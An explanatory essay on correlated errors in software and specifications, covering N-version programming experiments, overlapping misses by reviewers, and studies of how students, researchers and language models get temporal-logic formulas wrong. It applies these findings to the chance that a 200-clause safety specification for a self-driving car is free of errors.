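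Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the failures really are independent. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program that would decide from radar echoes whether a hypothetical missile defence system should launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, with instructions not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each one to avoid filtering out the same faults everywhere.

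They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. On average, a program failed 702 of the million tests.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that they would have done so on 127 if the failures had been independent.

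| Programs failing on the same test | Number of tests |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson calculated that the 1,255 joint failures they observed were 100.5 standard deviations above the 127 expected under independence. A gap of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their chosen confidence level of 99%. The clearest evidence is in the rows for three or more programs failing together, which total 704 tests, when fewer than one would be expected if the programs failed independently.

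Clustering made spreadsheets more likely to be free of errors, and here it made tests more likely to be free of failures. At least one program failed on 16,461 tests, compared with about 18,800 expected if the programs had failed independently. But a voting system fails when most of its programs are wrong at once, and clustering makes that more likely.

Programs from both universities had faults in common, so contact between the students does not explain the shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all 323 as well. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average.

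Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the program's limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees but not 180. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. They thought none of the common faults came from ambiguities in the specification, which they had rewritten after problems in an earlier experiment.

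The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also had faults that other programs shared.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), two NASA researchers explain how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of programmers, out of everybody who might have done the job, whose programs would fail on x. If two of them work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance:

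P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two separately written programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. The programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input that occurs in practice is equally hard.

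For example, suppose programs fail on 0.07% of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together about once in two million inputs. If 1% of inputs account for all the failures, each program fails on 7% of those inputs, and two programs fail together a hundred times as often.

In Knight and Leveson's data, an average pair of programs failed together on 13 tests in a million, whereas the square of the average failure rate would give 0.5 in a million. The difference is an estimate of the variance of θ. It implies that the standard deviation was about five times the average, so a few inputs were far harder than the rest.

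In Eckhardt and Lee's model, there is also a limit to how much extra programs can help. On inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, a majority vote becomes less reliable as the number of programs grows. With very many programs, the system fails on exactly those inputs. MAKER has the same limit at a move where its language model usually gives the same wrong answer.

A natural remedy is to make the programs differ on purpose. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs written by different methods and show that this reduces the chance of simultaneous failure. If each method has its own θ, the covariance between the θs replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance is small when inputs that are hard under one method are not especially hard under the other, and it can be negative.

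### Critics and later experiments

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's result. They said the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that experiments at their own university, UCLA, had found few identical faults when teams followed a rigorous process.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They add that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. None of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. A NASA group that included one of the critics tested for it on 20 programs written by a process close to UCLA's, and also found that the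 failures were not independent.

The reply lists failure rates for single programs and for majorities of three. The last column of this table shows roughly how often a majority of three would fail if the programs were independent and had the same average failure rate.

| Experiment | Programs | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.07% | 0.004% | 0.00015% |
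| NASA | 20 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 27% | 20% | 18% |

Voting still reduced the failure rate about 17-fold in Knight and Leveson's experiment and 30-fold in NASA's, the two experiments with reliable programs. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction in Knight and Leveson's would have been several hundredfold. They claimed that calculations based on independence overestimate the reliability of voting, not that voting is useless. The UCLA figures are hard to compare, since that experiment used only 100 tests, possibly chosen to be difficult.

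The overestimate matters most where the requirements are strictest. American aviation authorities expect critical systems on airliners to fail less than about once in a billion hours. Engineers can't confirm such a rate by testing, because a billion hours is 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that programs fail independently at that level either, and that subjective arguments are too weak to make it an axiom.

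### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification, word for word, to 23 language models in five agent systems, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

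Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Shape of Code compared the programs within each language and found 426 tests that more than one Pascal program failed, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. If the programs had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 6, 57 and 6. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson, who used almost the same specification, had found no ambiguity behind their common faults.

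Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a majority of three failed on 131 tests, compared with 387 for a single program. This was a threefold improvement, while the improvement for the students' programs was 17-fold. If failures had been independent, the average would have been about 0.3 tests.

But 11,844 of the groups, or 68%, never failed. These figures are close to what we would see if the same 18 of the 48 programs had failed together on all 429 tests and no other failures had coincided. In that case, the 11,890 groups with at most one of the 18 would never fail, and the average over all groups would be 134 failures. So the average improvement is a poor guide to how much any particular group improved. Most groups gained complete protection in this test, while a group with at least two of the 18 gained almost none against the shared faults.

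### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Reviewing a spreadsheet or a contract reduces its error rate in much the same way. If p is again the per-element error rate and a reviewer finds a share d of the errors, the remaining error rate is p(1 − d), provided the corrections introduce no new errors. A second reviewer with the same d reduces it to p(1 − d)², but only if the remaining errors are as easy to find as the ones the first reviewer found.

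Across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants, Panko reports an average error detection rate of 60%. Suppose an artifact has 100 elements and its authors get 2% of them wrong. The chance of at least one error, P, is then 86.7%. At that detection rate, one reviewer cuts the error rate to 0.8% and P to 55.2%. A second reviewer, if independent, cuts them to 0.32% and 27.4%. P falls just below 5% only with four independent reviewers.

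Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies here too, with errors in place of inputs. If some errors are harder to find than others, two reviewers will miss the same ones more often than independence predicts. There is strong evidence that errors differ in this way. Panko cites a 2004 study by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Three of the errors were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, half were each found by fewer than 40%, and nobody found all 14.

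According to rough rates in Panko's 2008 paper, inspectors find 85% to 99% of slips such as typing mistakes and 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, but almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as a missing cost or a misunderstood requirement. The table shows the share of errors that would remain in three imaginary cases, each with an average detection rate of 60%.

| Reviewers | All errors equally easy to find | Half found 90% of the time, half 30% | A fifth never found, the rest 75% of the time |
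| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17.2% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12.0% | 20.3% |

For the artifact with 100 elements, four reviewers would reduce P to 5.0%, 21.4% and 33.4% respectively. In the last case, no number of reviewers could bring it below 33%, because none of them would find the 0.4% of elements with hidden errors. A single reviewer would have the same effect in all three cases, so an average detection rate is enough to predict the effect of one review but not of several.

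Comparing groups with single inspectors could show whether people miss the same errors. According to Panko's 2008 paper, software inspectors find 40% to 60% of errors alone and 70% to 80% in groups. Three independent inspectors would together find 78% to 94%, so the group figure suggests some overlap in what they miss. But his 2016 paper puts the rate for single inspectors at 20% to 40%. Three of those would find 49% to 78% if they were independent, which removes the evidence of overlap. The two ranges presumably come from different sets of studies, and a proper test would need to record which errors each inspector missed.

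## Logical formulas written by people and by language models

A formal specification is a list of clauses written in logic, so that software can check a design against them. To apply the probability formula to a specification, we need to know how often people get a clause wrong, whether errors in different clauses are independent, and whether wrong clauses tend to allow too much or forbid too much. Since 2022, several research groups have studied formulas written by students, professionals and language models. Their results suggest that error rates are high, vary greatly from one requirement to another, and come largely from mistakes that many writers share.

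### A missing "always"

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula is true or false of a trace, which is the sequence of states a system passes through. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", LTL has four main operators: "always", "eventually", "next" (in the following state) and "until". Authors often write them as G, F, X and U.

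A formula without any of these operators applies only to the first state of the trace. This is easy to forget, because people who write requirements in English usually take "always" for granted. An exercise on the teaching website Alloy4Fun asks for a formula meaning that "a protected file is at no time sent to the trash". For a single file, the correct answer is

always not (protected and in the trash)

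One user's first attempt was the equivalent of

not (protected and in the trash)

This trace separates the two formulas.

| State | File protected | File in the trash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 and every later state | yes | yes |

The formula without "always" is true of this trace, because the file is not in the trash in state 1. The correct formula is false, because the file is both protected and in the trash from state 2 onwards. Software that used the shorter formula would therefore approve a file system that threw protected files away immediately after starting.

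A clause is too weak if it allows behaviour that its author meant to forbid, and too strict if it forbids behaviour that its author meant to allow. Leaving out "always" usually makes a clause too weak, since "always x" implies "x" but not the reverse. Leaving it out of the "if" part of a clause has the opposite effect. "If the light is always off, call a technician" becomes "if the light is off at the start, call a technician", which requires a call in more cases. Leaving out "eventually" usually makes a clause too strict, as when "the train eventually stops" becomes "the train is stationary now".

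### Students and researchers make the same mistakes

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand LTL. Two of the researchers had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and nobody in the room noticed. The researchers wanted to know how common such mistakes were, even among people with training.

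They collected answers from 90 students in a university logic course in 2020 and used them to design a set of questions. In 2021 they put these questions to 57 students in that year's course and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods (the use of logic to verify systems). In 2022 another 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered. The participants translated short formulas into English, translated English sentences into formulas, and judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas.

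All three groups made more errors translating English into LTL than translating LTL into English. The 2021 students got 47% of the translations into LTL wrong and 23% of those into English. The rates were 28% and 15% for the researchers, and 47% and 24% for the 2022 students. The table shows how many times each kind of error appeared in the translations into LTL. A wrong answer could contain several errors.

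| | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 285 | 58 | 55 |
| Wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| "Always" missing or added | 47 | 7 | 10 |
| Other missing constraint | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong or extra temporal operator | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct for another reading of the English | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Condition applied to the wrong state | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| "Eventually" missing or added | 10 | 0 | 3 |
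| Wrong variable or connective | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Other | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers made fewer errors, but the most common error was the same in every group. Problems with "always" accounted for 31%, 37% and 30% of the errors respectively. In each group, every question had at least one answer with a missing "always". The notation made little difference. The 2020 students used the letters G, F, X and U, the later students wrote operators as English words, and the researchers could use whichever notation they liked. The subject also changed, from a panel of coloured lights in 2021 to a locomotive in 2022.

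Two people working independently are therefore likely to leave out the same "always". This resembles the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. Comparing two people's versions of a clause thus catches fewer errors than it would if their errors were unrelated.

Most of the errors in the "always" row are omissions, and all of the errors in the row below it leave out part of what the sentence required. Together these rows make up between 50% and 58% of the errors in each group, so at least half of the errors were of kinds that usually make a formula too weak. Some of the others made formulas too strict. A common one was

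(always red) until (not red)

which requires the light to stay on forever and also to go off. Greenman and colleagues describe this formula as impossible to satisfy. Strictly, it is true if the light is off in the first state, because "until" then requires nothing of the light beforehand. But it rules out every trace in which the light starts on, which is presumably the case that the students had in mind.

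The 2021 error rate of 47% is slightly too high as a measure of misunderstanding LTL, because it includes 18 answers that were correct for a different reading of the English, such as taking "blue will turn on" to mean that blue must be off first. Without them the rate would be 41%. But a clause that matches the wrong reading is still wrong for whoever wrote the requirement, so 47% may be the better figure for a specification.

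Some errors are slips, which can happen anywhere, and others come from a misconception, which causes an error each time the author uses the same idea. For example, "x until y" in LTL guarantees that y eventually happens, but about half of the 2021 students, most of the 2022 students and two researchers read it as allowing y never to happen. If someone with this misconception writes "the valve stays closed until an operator opens it" in LTL, the clause will be too strict, because it forbids traces in which nobody ever opens the valve.

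Misconceptions make errors cluster by author. Suppose half of all authors get every clause containing "until" wrong and the other half get every one right. Among specifications with five such clauses, 50% would contain an error, compared with 97% if each clause independently had a 50% chance of being wrong. The real effect is probably smaller, since people misread "until" far more often when reading formulas than when writing them. The misreading may therefore cause more errors in reviews of a specification than in its first draft.

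### Too weak, too strict and both at once

In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) analysed a much larger sample, 93,283 submissions to 183 exercises on the website Alloy4Fun from 2019 to 2023. The website gives novices requirements in English to turn into formulas in Alloy, a logic-based language for describing software designs. It compares each formula with a hidden correct one. If the two are not logically equivalent, the user sees a situation in which one is true and the other false, and can try again.

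Novices got 37% of their submissions right in relational logic, which describes sets and the links between them. They got 24% right in both first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is", and temporal logic. But 29% of all submissions contained syntax or type errors, which the software rejects automatically. The table excludes these errors because nobody would leave them in a finished specification.

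| Logic | Formulas | Correct | Too weak | Too strict | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relational | 8,418 | 52% | 10% | 13% | 24% |
| Propositional ("and", "or", "if") | 966 | 40% | 11% | 18% | 30% |
| First-order | 51,474 | 34% | 20% | 12% | 34% |
| Temporal | 5,107 | 30% | 20% | 15% | 36% |

Purely too-weak formulas make up about 7% of all submissions, including those that the software rejected, in the two simpler logics and about 15% in the two more complex ones. The share of purely too-strict formulas doesn't follow this pattern. Among the wrong temporal formulas, 79% allow something they should forbid, counting those in both the "too weak" column and the "both" column.

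A formula can be both too weak and too strict. One exercise asked for a formula stating that components built of dangerous parts are also dangerous, meaning that a component with at least one dangerous part is dangerous. Twenty novices instead wrote that a component is dangerous if all its parts are. This formula is too weak because it allows a component with one dangerous part and one safe part to count as safe. It is also too strict because "all its parts are dangerous" is true of a component with no parts, so such a component must count as dangerous.

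Novices made the same errors surprisingly often. Jovanovic and Sullivan found 12,459 too-weak formulas, but only 1,225 of them (10%) were logically distinct, compared with 20% of the too-strict formulas and 36% of those that were both too weak and too strict. Wrong formulas that at least ten novices had submitted in the same form made up 26% of all the wrong formulas that the software could read, and 43% of the too-weak ones.

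All of these are rates per submission, so they overstate the error rate per clause. Someone who gets a formula right on the sixth try contributes five errors and one success. If we count each user once per exercise, 31% were right the first time and 67% were right eventually. The feedback therefore cut the error rate from 69% to 33%. Users who never succeeded gave up after an average of about six submissions.

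The error rate also varied between sets of exercises. In a temporal logic set about a file system, 41% of attempts were right the first time and 81% eventually. In another set, about a train station, the figures were 23% and 61%. Since the train station formulas were longer, an error rate measured on short clauses would be too low for them.

People writing real specifications do not get this kind of feedback, because it requires the correct formula, which is what they are trying to write. They can instead ask Alloy to generate examples that satisfy their own formula and look for anything wrong. Jovanovic and Sullivan explain that if the formula is too weak, Alloy may produce an example that the author recognises as wrong, but if it is too strict, the author can detect the error only by noticing that an expected example never appears. Alloy can produce hundreds of examples, so either kind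 of error is easy to miss.

### Judging a whole specification

These studies scored one clause at a time, but Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to judge whole specifications. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to temporal logic, so that a formula can require a value to stay below 1.69 between times 470 and 491. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid, and had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

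On average, the participants got 45% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have done better, scoring about 50%.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but when a specification allowed losing plans, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan instead of checking whether every plan wins. A specification that allows losing plans is too weak, so participants were worst at spotting the kind of error that people often make when they write first-order and temporal formulas.

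Siu and colleagues found the same bias when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data. People recognised traces that satisfied a formula more reliably than traces that violated it. Earlier experiments with Z, an older specification language, had also found that people tend to confirm what they read.

People who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether training would help. Average accuracy was 65%, and active learning, with or without feedback, made no significant difference.

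If people judge a specification by checking its parts, and each part might mislead them, accuracy should fall as specifications get longer. Siu and colleagues tested specifications of 17 to 49 symbols and found only a slight drop in accuracy with length, which was not statistically significant. This is a weak test because the range of lengths was small and most answers were wrong anyway. Siu told MIT News that the rules were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

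It also tests reading, not writing. None of these studies measured both the error rate per clause and the share of specifications with no errors, so the probability formula remains untested for specifications. Harada and colleagues made both kinds of measurement for language models following lists of instructions.

### Two requirements that defeated most models

Language models can now write the formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from seven software requirements documents. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, producing 450 formulas in total. Newcomb and Ochoa evaluated them by hand and accepted any formula that captured the requirement's meaning, even if it differed from their own.

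The models got about 75% of the formulas right. On a single try, the best model, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time and the worst, GPT 5-mini, 63%. Accuracy varied far more between requirements. The models were right every time on two of the 15 requirements, but only 17% of the time on one and 27% on another. The last two accounted for 47 of the 114 wrong formulas.

| Requirement | Difficulty, as rated by Newcomb and Ochoa | Right on a single try | Models right at least once in five tries |
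| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (manual override) | Medium | 17% | 2 of 6 |
| 8 (who may talk on a call) | Hard | 27% | 3 of 6 |
| 15 | Very hard | 47% | 5 of 6 |
| 13 | Very hard | 83% | 6 of 6 |
| 10 (retrying a failed set-up) | Hard | 100% | 6 of 6 |

Requirement 6 allows operators to override an automatic system by hand, except under two special conditions. Many of the models' formulas had the implication the wrong way round. A typical formula from GPT 5-mini was, in words,

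always (if the automatic mode is active and neither condition holds, then operators may override in the next state)

The formula requires the system to permit an override when neither special condition holds, but it doesn't forbid one when either condition does. In that case the "if" part is false, so the whole implication is true whatever the system does. A system that always permitted an override would satisfy the formula, even though the requirement was meant to prevent some overrides. The formula is too weak, but it looks plausible enough for a reviewer to miss the error.

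Under requirement 8, only the person who started a call can talk, and everyone else can only listen. The models often wrote a formula that covered only the caller or only the listeners. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that models do well when each phrase of a requirement corresponds to a logical operator, and badly when they have to work out what a rule about permissions or exceptions implies. The researchers' difficulty ratings did not predict the results well, since all six models were right every time on one of the "hard" requirements.

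Asking several models and taking a majority vote would not have produced a correct formula for Requirement 6, because four of the six models never wrote one. Repeating the question to one model helps less than the average success rate suggests. If every try by every model had an independent 17% chance of being right, we would expect 60% of models to succeed at least once in five tries, but only two of the six did. With so few models, that gap could easily be chance. The difference between requirements is too large for chance to explain, so a single average error rate describes none of them well.

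Errors that loosened a requirement were more common than errors that tightened it. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 cases in which a formula could be true when a system violated the requirement, 32 in which it omitted part of the requirement, and seven in which it added an implication that the requirement didn't contain. They also counted 20 errors of style, such as defining a variable that the formula never used. If those were all in formulas with no other fault, excluding them would lower the error rate from 25% to 21%.

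In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a system to translate requirements into logical formulas, using pairs of requirements and formulas from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. Only 27.8% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the reference formula for the same requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tried, got 15.4% when given five examples.

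The gap between error rates of 25% and 72% comes partly from differences in scoring. Quansah and Bonnah accepted only formulas that matched one reference, so they would have counted a reasonable alternative reading as an error. They also required formulas to use variables from a list of definitions, and the general-purpose models failed mainly by using the wrong ones. Their requirements may also have been harder, and the general-purpose models they compared were older than most of Newcomb and Ochoa's. An error rate for machine translation is therefore of little use unless we know which requirements the researchers chose and what they counted as correct.

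### What automatic checks catch

Software can detect some wrong formulas without knowing what the author meant. It can reject a formula with invalid syntax, a contradiction that no trace satisfies, or a formula that every trace satisfies. The last two are the extreme cases of formulas that are too strict and too weak, respectively.

Quansah and Bonnah ran these checks on their system's formulas. Of the wrong ones, 8.7% had invalid syntax, 12.3% were contradictions and 7.4% were always true, so the checks caught 28.4% of errors. The other 71.6% passed the checks but meant something else. In a sample of 100 of these, the most common problem (41%) was an operator that applied to the wrong part of the formula, such as "(p until q) implies r" instead of "p until (q implies r)". Another 28% used a similar but wrong operator, most often a weaker version of "until" that doesn't guarantee that the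 awaited event will happen. Students missed the same distinction between the two versions of "until".

The figure of 28.4% may be too high. Quansah and Bonnah also report that 86.2% of all formulas passed the three checks. Since 72.2% of all formulas were wrong, the 13.8% that failed could include at most 19% of the wrong ones. With either figure, the checks would lower the error rate only a little, from 72% of all formulas to between 65% and 68% of those that passed.

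The system also tried to repair formulas that failed a check. Repaired formulas matched the reference 18.4% of the time, compared with 29.1% for those that needed no repair. A repair can make a formula pass the checks without giving it the right meaning. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' retry procedure keeps any wrong result that passes.

Engineers who have a model of the system, as well as the formula, can run another check. Hardware designers use programs called model checkers to test whether every possible behaviour of a design satisfies a formula. A typical formula is

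always (if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant)

If the design never produces a request, the formula is true whether or not the design would grant one. This is a vacuous pass. More generally, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it has no effect on the result. The missing "always" in the file example could show up this way. If the trash is always empty at the start, the shorter formula is true whether or not the file is protected, so the word "protected" has no effect.

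Beer and colleagues, who introduced a method for detecting vacuous passes, wrote that when engineers first run a model checker on a new chip, about 20% of the formulas usually pass this way. They added that there was a genuine fault behind every such pass. The 20% figure summarizes their experience and is not a count from a study, but it is valuable because it comes from professional work. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), checking for vacuous passes has since become a standard step in commercial model checkers.

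The error rate per clause in first drafts of hardware specifications could be higher or lower than 20%. It could be lower because, according to Beer and colleagues, the problem may be in the design or in the assumptions about its environment instead of the formula. In the example of requests and grants, the formula could be correct and the designers might have forgotten to connect the part that sends requests. The rate could be higher because the 20% leaves out wrong formulas that do not pass vacuously, including all those that fail.

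### From first drafts to checked work

The error rates in these studies are for first drafts or for work with limited checking, like the 6.9% of spreadsheet cells that auditors flagged before the developers revised their models. The rates would probably be lower in a finished professional specification, for several reasons. Greenman and colleagues asked their students to check only the syntax of their formulas, though the students normally had software that could also test the meaning. The students also received full credit for any honest attempt, even if it was wrong. Most of the other people who wrote formulas were novices, and the researchers' 28% error rate shows that people with more experience do better. Siu and colleagues note that in the older experiments with Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than coursework did.

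However, professional specifications have difficulties that the exercises lacked. The requirements in Greenman and colleagues' surveys were single sentences about three lights or a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. Clauses in professional specifications are often longer, and depend on each other and on facts about the system that the author may have misunderstood.

If experts get 28% of clauses wrong at first, checking must remove more than 96% of the errors to reduce the rate to 1%. A reviewer who finds 60% of errors, the average in Panko's spreadsheet experiments, would leave an error rate of 11.2%. Four such reviewers would be needed to bring the rate below 1%, even if they missed errors independently. The studies of temporal logic suggest that their misses would not be independent, since reviewers tend to accept formulas that are too weak and many of them misread "until"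 in the same way.

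## A safety specification with 200 clauses

Suppose a company writes a safety specification for a self-driving car, with 200 logical clauses that must all hold. Studies of people and language models writing formulas give error rates for single clauses, but the company needs to know whether the whole specification is right. At those rates, it almost certainly contains at least one error if errors are independent. The probability is much lower if errors cluster, reviewers catch some of them, or only dangerous errors count.

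### Published clauses for road vehicles

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned nine German motorway rules into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". They worked from the German traffic regulations, an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. In words, their rule about following distance is

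always (if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not cut in during the last three seconds, then keep a safe distance from it)

Terms such as "ahead" and "safe distance" are predicates, which are statements about the traffic that are true or false at each moment. Each predicate has its own definition, which several clauses may share.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) identifies 13 German rules for dual carriageways and writes six of them in the same "always (if …, then …)" form. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) adds rules for junctions. Each set covers a small part of driving. A specification that also covered pedestrians, parking, breakdowns and police signals could plausibly reach 200 clauses.

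The motorway rules also allow a small test of the formula, where the artifact is a drive and each element is a rule the driver might break. Maierhofer and colleagues checked eight of the rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% of the vehicles kept a safe distance and 78% kept to the speed limit, while compliance with each of the other six rules was between 95% and 100%. If violations were independent, 54% of vehicles would have broken at least one rule. The actual figure was 63%, and the highest possible was 65%, the sum of the separate violation rates.

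Almost no driver therefore committed more than one violation, which is the opposite of clustering. This is probably because a driver needs an open road to speed and a car in front to follow too closely. The formula rarely gives too low a figure, but it does here because a driver who obeys one rule is more likely to break another.

### What a safety guarantee requires

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI systems supply mathematical guarantees of safety. Their approach has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Given the world model, a verifier then supplies either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it does.

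Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0, no specification, to 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Hand-written clauses are at level 3 if they cover limited properties and level 6 if they cover comprehensive ones. A list of 200 traffic clauses would be at one of those two levels, depending on how much of driving it covered. For an autonomous vehicle, they suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority, and a smaller core specification that a backup system maintains in unfamiliar conditions.

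The same formula applies to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n time steps, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and ten steps per second, the probability after an hour is at least about 96.5%. This guarantee covers only the specification as written, so errors in the clauses are a separate risk.

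The 2026 paper *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an error in security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved correct. One routine in an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM encoded two bits in each number, which was right for the smallest set of parameters but wrong for the larger ones. All the required proofs succeeded, and the program passed tests against known answers for the smallest set. Only the tests for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

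In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme, Ammann expects this problem to become more important. As AI agents take over the search for proofs, she writes, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully. The programme therefore plans to develop tools that help auditors find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

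### The plain formula

| Error rate per clause | Average number of wrong clauses | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2 | 86.6% |
| 2% | 4 | 98.2% |
| 5% | 10 | >99.99% |

A 95% chance of no error in the specification requires an error rate of at most 0.0256% per clause, or one wrong clause in about 3,900. At that rate, authors would make an average of about one mistake per 20 specifications of this length. Even a 50% chance of no error requires a rate of no more than one wrong clause in 289.

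The three rates in the table are assumptions about finished work. The studies of temporal logic found much higher rates for first drafts, but one measurement does fall in the table's range. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that attempts to prove theorems about a collection of program specifications exposed errors in 31 problems, or 1.0%. Each problem stated its postcondition, which is what a program's output must satisfy, both as a logical formula and as runnable code. In 26 of the 31, the proof attempt failed because the two versions disagreed about some valid input.

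If the two versions share a misreading of the problem, they agree and the proof succeeds. The *AuXSpec* project relied on human reviewers to notice such errors, so 1.0% is a lower limit on the share of problems with errors before the repairs. The error rate per clause could be somewhat lower than the share of faulty problems, because a problem can contain several logical conditions.

The rest of the calculations start from 2%, where the plain formula gives a 98.2% chance of at least one error.

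### Clustering

If error rates vary between authors, more specifications are free of errors than the plain formula predicts. With an average of four errors and k = 1 in the clustering formula that chip makers use, the chance of no error is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, compared with 1.8% for independent errors. The specifications with errors then average five errors each. With k = 0.36, the value that best fits the audit of 25 workbooks, the chance of no error is 41%. However, that value of k partly reflects differences in size between the workbooks.

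With the same beta distribution as before (α = 1 and β = 49, an average error rate of 2%), the chance that all 200 clauses are right is 19.7% before any review. If a reviewer who misses nothing checks the first 50 and finds them all correct, that chance rises to 99/249, or 39.8%, which is still a poor basis for a safety guarantee.

### Shared definitions

Errors can also cluster within one specification when many clauses use the same predicate. Seven of Maierhofer and colleagues' nine motorway rules depend on the definition of "in front of". The rule against stopping, for instance, has an exception for congestion, and the definition of congestion counts the slow vehicles in front. If the definition of "in front of" were wrong, all seven rules could be wrong.

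Suppose the 200 clauses use only 15 predicates, each with a 2% chance of a wrong definition, and the clauses contain no other errors. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.98^15, or 26%, compared with 98% when each clause independently has a 2% chance of error. But if every clause uses three predicates, each predicate appears in 40 clauses on average, so one wrong definition makes about 40 clauses wrong. The average number of wrong clauses per specification therefore rises from 4 to about 12.

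Fifteen predicates is an optimistic estimate for 200 clauses. Esterle and colleagues needed 19 predicates for six rules, and the formulas for the nine motorway rules contain 33. Predicates should be reused more as a specification grows, but even 100 predicates, each with a 2% error rate, would give an 86.7% chance of at least one wrong definition. Authors can also combine correct predicates wrongly, for example by leaving out "always". If the 200 clauses and the 15 predicates each have a 2% error rate, the chance of at least one error among the 215 elements is 98.7%.

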